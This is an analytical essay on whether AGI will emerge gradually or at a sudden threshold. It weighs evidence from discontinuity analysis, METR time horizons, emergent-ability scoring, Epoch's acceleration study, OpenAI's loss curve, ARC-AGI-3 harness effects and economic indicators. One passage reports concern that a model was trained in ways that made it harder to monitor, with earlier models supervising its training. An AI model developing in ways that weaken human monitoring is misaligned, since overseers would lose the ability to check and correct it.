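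But this list mixes people who changed their minds with people who used a looser standard from the start. Agüera y Arcas doesn't require a high level of performance, so he could declare AGI before Astra or any of its recent predecessors existed. For the list to be evidence of gradual arrival, some people must have kept the same standard until machines met it. ARC Prize did this with its measure of efficiency, and Forrester did it with an easier set of criteria, but two cases are not many. The gradual-arrival reading is also hard to refute, because someone could still offer it if people were arguing about AGI in 2036.

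The objections to calling Astra AGI rest on specific shortcomings: it failed at a large share of professional tasks, did not retain what it learned, and was much less dependable than its best results suggest. 虎嗅 reports that it could handle tasks of about 12 hours with 50% reliability, but only tasks of about 70 minutes with 80% reliability. On that evidence, Astra in September 2026 met some of the looser definitions of AGI but had not been shown to meet OpenAI's. Better results could change this even if people still disagreed about the definition.

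People were also arguing about more pressing issues than whether Astra was AGI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that much of the discussion before the launch was about whether OpenAI had trained Astra in ways that made it harder for people to monitor. Siegler thought the AGI declaration might matter far less than earlier models' role in supervising Astra's training, which could be a step towards AI that improves itself.

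The essay in 虎嗅 on the Microsoft contract proposes watching for a different threshold, the point at which organisations can no longer work without AI. A company whose AI is right 80% of the time keeps staff who can take over. If the AI is right 99.99% of the time, paying for those staff looks wasteful, so the company lets them go and the remaining employees forget how to do the work. No laboratory would announce this change. It would appear gradually in hiring plans and training budgets, and it could happen with a system that nobody calls AGI. Dependence is a poor definition of AGI, because organisations also depend on simpler technologies such as electricity. But it does show how much damage an AI failure would do, which officials may need to know sooner than whether Brockman was right.

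## Which observations would tell gradual emergence from a sudden threshold

The dispute over Astra was about whether one model had crossed a threshold. Settling it would not have shown whether AI got there gradually or suddenly, because a model can cross a threshold through a small improvement or a large one. To tell these apart, people need measurements from before and after the crossing, and they have to agree on how large an improvement counts as sudden.

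### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* expresses sudden jumps in years of past progress. It extends the past trend in some measure of progress to the date of a new invention, then calculates how many years at the earlier rate would have closed the gap between the trend and the invention. AI Impacts calls a substantial jump above the trend a discontinuity. In its example, chess program ratings jumped in 2007 by slightly more than five years' worth of progress.

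METR's time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Suppose a trend with this doubling time predicts a horizon of two hours and a new model reaches 16 hours. That is three doublings above the prediction, so the model is 21 months ahead. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same model would be less than 11 months ahead. The size of a jump therefore depends on which past period people extrapolate from, and AI Impacts says it uses judgement to choose that period.

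AI Impacts found that sudden jumps worth more than about ten years of progress at the previous pace are rare on measures people care about. In a count it hadn't finished, it had verified about five and knew of several other likely cases. It left out measures that start from zero, because the first of anything would count as an infinite jump. After a longer search, the group reported in 2020 that ten events had each brought more than a century of progress at once on at least one measure. One was a new superconductor, a material that carries electricity without resistance when it is cold enough. The highest temperature at which any known material did this rose from 4 to 23 degrees above absolute zero between 1911 and 1973, or about 0.3 degrees a year. The record reached 35 degrees in 1986 and 93 in 1987. At the old pace, that last rise would have taken nearly two centuries.

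A jump equal to ten years of progress is a very demanding standard for AI. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, ten years is about 17 doublings, which would take it from 27 hours to almost four million, or nearly 2,000 years of full-time work. A model only 21 months ahead of the trend would have a time horizon of 216 hours, more than a month of full-time work. Employers would notice that at once, but it would fall far short of the jumps AI Impacts found to be rare. The historical record is therefore weak evidence against jumps big enough to surprise people.

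AI Impacts also considered arguments that AGI is especially likely to bring a discontinuity, and found none of them convincing. It points out that an intelligence explosion would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last. If successive doublings take 6, 4.8 and 3.84 months, a forecaster who expects each to take as long as the previous one will be off by about a month each time. No single model would look like a leap, even though growth was becoming explosive. Anyone watching for a sudden threshold therefore has to check whether the trend is accelerating, as well as whether a model is above it.

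A single model's score can't show whether progress jumped once or became faster. Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year, and a new model scores 10 points above the trend. If later models stay 10 points above the old trend, progress jumped once and then returned to its earlier pace. If the gap keeps growing, progress has become faster.

This problem arose in the spring of 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which represented about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own capability index. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered four explanations. The result might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have made a one-off increase in computing power (Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model). AI might have learned general skills that help with long tasks of every kind, or it might have made Anthropic's researchers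 much faster. Todd thought one of the first two explanations was most likely.

Another test, which Todd named in advance, was whether Mythos would reach a time horizon of about six hours at 80% success. It seems to have fallen short, because in October he expected the leading models to reach that level only around the end of the year. But Anthropic's later models did not return to the old pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the company's scores and found they fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope about 1.6 times as steep as before. It took half a year of further models to see this, and there are still few data points.

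### Jumps that come from the scoring

The choice of measure can also make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose a model has to get all 20 steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the task about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it completes the task 12% of the time, and at 98%, 67% of the time. Someone who measures only finished tasks will see a nearly useless model become fairly dependable, even though it was already good at the individual steps and gradually got better at them.

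This arithmetic is central to a dispute about emergent abilities. Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of examples. In three-digit addition, models across a wide range of sizes scored close to zero, but above a certain size, scores rose sharply. If abilities really appear this way, general intelligence might too.

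Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that the jumps came mostly from the scoring. A sum usually counts as correct only if every digit is right, just as the 20-step task counts only if every step is right. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the same models' scores rose smoothly with size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent cases of emergence came from two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. Schaeffer and colleagues also made image-recognition networks seem to show emergent abilities by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

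Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, noting that small models' loss on the correct answers was already improving while their scores stayed flat. But they doubted that strict scoring explained everything, because they also found jumps on tests where the model only had to choose a category.

Later research partly supports both sides. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. On several tests, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain point, then rose, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) found that they could bring out an ability in smaller models by training them briefly on the task, and use this to predict when larger models would have it without the extra training. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 says the company predicted the model's results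 on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. But the report also describes a test on which models had been getting worse as they grew, until GPT-4 did very well.

Schaeffer and colleagues called emergent abilities a possible mirage. That describes what happens within the 20-step task well, but the jump in finished tasks still matters to the people who need them done. A hospital that needs all 20 steps right gets almost nothing from a model that is 80% accurate on each step and a great deal from one that is 98% accurate. A jump that comes from the scoring is also easier to prepare for than a true discontinuity, because anyone who measures accuracy on each step can see it coming.

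### A faster trend on three measures of four

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change in the pace of progress on four measures: Epoch's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score; METR's time horizon; an index of mathematics tests; and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that would reach infinity on a particular date.

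A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the models released up to some date, compared the curve's predictions with the next six months of results, then moved the date forward and repeated the process.

There was strong evidence that progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML. The most accurate description was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, so their arrival in 2024 brought both a jump and a faster trend. But several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data can't show whether the pace is still increasing.

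The result gives some support to both views of how AGI will arrive. One fairly simple change in method raised several abilities within months, as Yudkowsky would expect. But the change doubled or tripled the pace of progress without producing AGI, which fits gradual emergence. The three measures overlap because ECI includes mathematics tests, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

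Progress on WeirdML showed no acceleration. The benchmark allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not been training for. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. If reasoning models had crossed a general threshold, progress on WeirdML should have accelerated too. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a modest change.

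ECI also shows that the steps since then have been small. Epoch AI's data contain eight record scores from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, and a straight line through them rises by about 13 points a year. None of the eight is more than about a month ahead of the line. Each score is uncertain by two or three points, so the data could hide a jump equal to two months of progress but not two years.

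A trend for the whole field can also hide differences between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024) breaks the ECI record down by company. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, and because OpenAI was then in the lead, the whole field seemed to accelerate. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled only in late 2025, perhaps simply because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. If AI assistance had doubled the pace of the leading models a second time, they would now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and nostalgebraist finds no sign of that.

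METR, by contrast, attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR's estimate of the acceleration may be lower when it includes other developers' models because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do. That would fit with Anthropic catching up. However, METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not. If Anthropic was catching up, its pace should settle at about double the old one. If AI is instead speeding up research, the pace should keep rising, and other companies with equally good coding agents should accelerate too.

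### The break in OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend put the speedup at between four and ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

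Nine months at the new pace reduce the loss by about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old pace. By AI Impacts' method, OpenAI was therefore about four and a half years ahead of its earlier trend by November, nearly as far as the chess programs of 2007 were ahead of theirs. This drop in loss means that the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token has risen by about an eighth, for example from 40% to 45%.

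Part of the contrast might come from how OpenAI measures loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict. If a model gives two short tokens a probability of 80% each, its loss is 0.22 per token. If one long token covers the same text, the probability is 64% and the loss is 0.45 per token, though the model is no worse. The change could have made progress before 2026 look slower than it was, but it can't explain a break in 2026, because GPT-4o came out in 2024. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact for other reasons. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test sample is small.

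If the break is real, it may be a delayed catch-up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem in about March 2026, two years of research and a large stock of unused computing power took effect at once. Brockman had described the new model in similar terms. On this account, the flat years and the steep months are part of one trend. Averaged over the four years from late 2022, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.047 a year, only about twice the pace before the break.

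Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against computing power instead of dates. That would help, because much more computing power and much better methods can produce the same curve over time. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change was less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. This fits gw's explanation well. If gw is right, the steep fall should end once OpenAI has used up its backlog, and the next few models should show whether it does.

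The abilities of finished models stayed on trend. Techkoll reports that neither ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a change when the loss does. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use the many tokens they write while working on a problem, and that this skill can improve without a change in loss.

Figures from Anthropic support this suggestion. GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss but very different abilities. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either, 0.876 compared with about 0.90, but scored below o3 on Anthropic's capability index. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) reports that open-weight reasoning models with the same loss still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. Roughly half of their progress therefore came from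 something other than better prediction.

The most likely explanation is that reinforcement learning produced most of OpenAI's progress from 2024 to 2025, while pretraining barely advanced, and that pretraining began to contribute again in 2026. Together they raised ability fairly smoothly, much like Kurzweil's successive S-curves. The loss curve is therefore good evidence that pretraining sped up at one company, but poor evidence of a threshold in general intelligence.

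### ARC-AGI-3 from under 1% to 99.9%

Of the widely discussed AI results of 2026, the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores looks most like a sudden threshold. The best score rose from under 1% in March to 62.7% in September, when ARC Prize tested Astra with its standard harness at a cost of $26,000. Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness.

The gap between the two September scores comes from the harness, the software around the model (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol did three times as well once the harness let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. In one game, no leading model had solved any level after the first with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's.

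That jump happened without any change to the model. It counts if people are measuring what a company can sell, but not if they are measuring the model itself. Better software for sharing knowledge between agents might similarly make a network of them much more capable overnight.

Astra's 62.7% is harder to explain away, because the harness was standard. *GPT-6 Astra* (Januschewsky, 2026) gives the previous model's score a few months earlier as 7.8%, so progress did not go straight from nothing to success. Percentages are misleading near zero, and odds are fairer to the earlier models. Going from 1% to 7.8% multiplies the odds of success by about 8, and going from 7.8% to 62.7% multiplies them by about 20, so Astra was an unusually large step even when measured in odds.

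The games' level structure exaggerates such jumps, because a player has to finish each level to reach the next. In a six-level game that ends at the first failure, a player with a 30% chance of passing each level completes about 7% of the game on average, while one with a 90% chance completes about 70%. Tripling the chance of passing a level therefore raises the average result about tenfold. For the same reason, the completion rate for whole tasks rises faster than the success rate on their individual steps.

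ARC Prize also designed the test to be easy for people and very hard for the models of early 2026. Scores on tests like this one nearly always start near zero, because a new test that models could already half solve would be of little use. Any rapid improvement then looks like a leap. AI Impacts' method gives no sensible number of years here because there was almost no earlier progress to extend. Researchers would need to test models from 2023 to 2025 on the games, with the same harness, to find out how far above the trend Astra was.

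Other systems soon reached a similar level. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's public competition with a score of 72.56%, using software that anyone can run offline. The competition and the Astra test may not have used the same games, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But if Astra had depended on a breakthrough that only OpenAI had, a small competitor would probably not have come this close within three months. ARC-AGI-3 therefore shows very fast progress in learning unfamiliar games, though part of the gain is due to harnesses and scoring. There are too few earlier results to tell whether this progress was a sudden jump or a faster trend.

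### Six observations to watch

It would be most informative to track abilities that have little in common. If reasoning about law, running a shop and learning a new game all improved suddenly in the same model, without special training for any of them, it would be hard to attribute the jump to the scoring or a change in one company's training data. So far, progress has been fastest where computers can check the answers, and even there the scores can overstate what the models can do. METR's *Notes* report that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

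A system could still become AGI without any such jump. AI Impacts discusses the argument that a machine has to reach a minimum standard in every ability before it can replace a person, by which time it will be far better than people at some of them. Suppose a typical person scores 100 on each of ten abilities, and a system scores 150 on nine and 95 on the tenth. A five-point gain on the tenth would make it AGI. If that ability were learning on the job, the gain might matter enormously to employers, even though no score had jumped.

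Forecasts from smaller models can help tell the two views apart only if they predict abilities. Kaplan writes that loss can forecast the strength of a model after pretraining, but a successful forecast of loss fits both views, since Yudkowsky expects some smooth curves to have abrupt results. In response to OpenAI's figures, he said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A laboratory could test whether abilities are predictable by publishing, before it trains a large model, how well it expects the model to do at each step of many different tasks.

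The leader's margin has to be measured more than once, because companies overtake one another for ordinary reasons. Suppose a leader is three months ahead and starts to progress twice as fast, while its rival keeps its old pace. After a year, the leader will have made 24 months of progress at the rival's pace and the rival 12, so the margin will have grown from three months to 15. A margin that grew like this for a year would be hard to explain without feedback or a secret method.

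Unreleased models can be far ahead of public ones simply because a company delays their release. On Anthropic's index, dprkay found two cases where an internal model led a public one by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. The reports of much stronger hidden models came later, and outsiders have no scores for those. To interpret a growing gap, outsiders would need to know when the company finished training each model.

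AI's growing share of research also has more than one interpretation. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Mythos made them four times as productive, but Todd thought the true figure was nearer 1.6, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast because experiments also need chips. Epoch AI found that on a small but growing share of working days, contributors to OpenAI's Codex produced code that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Results like these fit both the early stages of an intelligence explosion and steady improvement in AI as a tool. It would be more useful to know whether each doubling of ability takes less time than the one before.

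The growth rate of total AI revenue can rise even when no individual company's growth rate does. Todd found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. A similar pattern would appear if one company with revenue of 90 tripled its revenue every year and another with revenue of 10 grew tenfold every year. Their combined revenue would grow 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company would make up more and more of the total.

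Todd also recommends watching the price of computing power. Renting an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, cost around $2 an hour in the spring of 2026, and he estimated that one chip could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If AI could fully replace office workers who earn $50 an hour, companies would bid the price far higher. Rents had risen 30% in four months, after years of falling about 30% annually. A shortage of chips could cause the same rise without any change in what AI can do, so the price is most useful alongside measures of productivity at the companies renting the chips.

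| Observation | If AGI emerges gradually | If AGI comes as a sudden threshold | Does it tell the views apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated abilities rising together | Each improves at its own pace, mostly where developers are working on it | Many jump in the same model, including some that nobody trained for | Yes, if the tests are independent and the harness stays the same |
| Forecasts from smaller models | Forecasts of success at each step are roughly right | Forecasts of ability are far too low, even for single steps | Yes for abilities; **accurate forecasts of loss fit both** |
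| The leader's margin | It stays at a few months, and the lead changes hands | One company's margin keeps growing until rivals can't catch up | Yes, if the margin grows for a year or more |
| Unreleased against public models | The gap depends on how long companies delay release | The gap grows even if the delay stays the same | **A large gap fits both** |
| AI's share of research | It rises while ability doubles at a steady rate | It rises, and each doubling of ability becomes shorter | **A rising share fits both**; shorter doublings favour a threshold |
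| Productivity | Growth rises for years before AI far surpasses people, or the gains blend into ordinary growth | Growth stays ordinary until AI is already far more capable than people | **Ordinary growth fits both**; years of very fast growth beforehand would favour gradual emergence |
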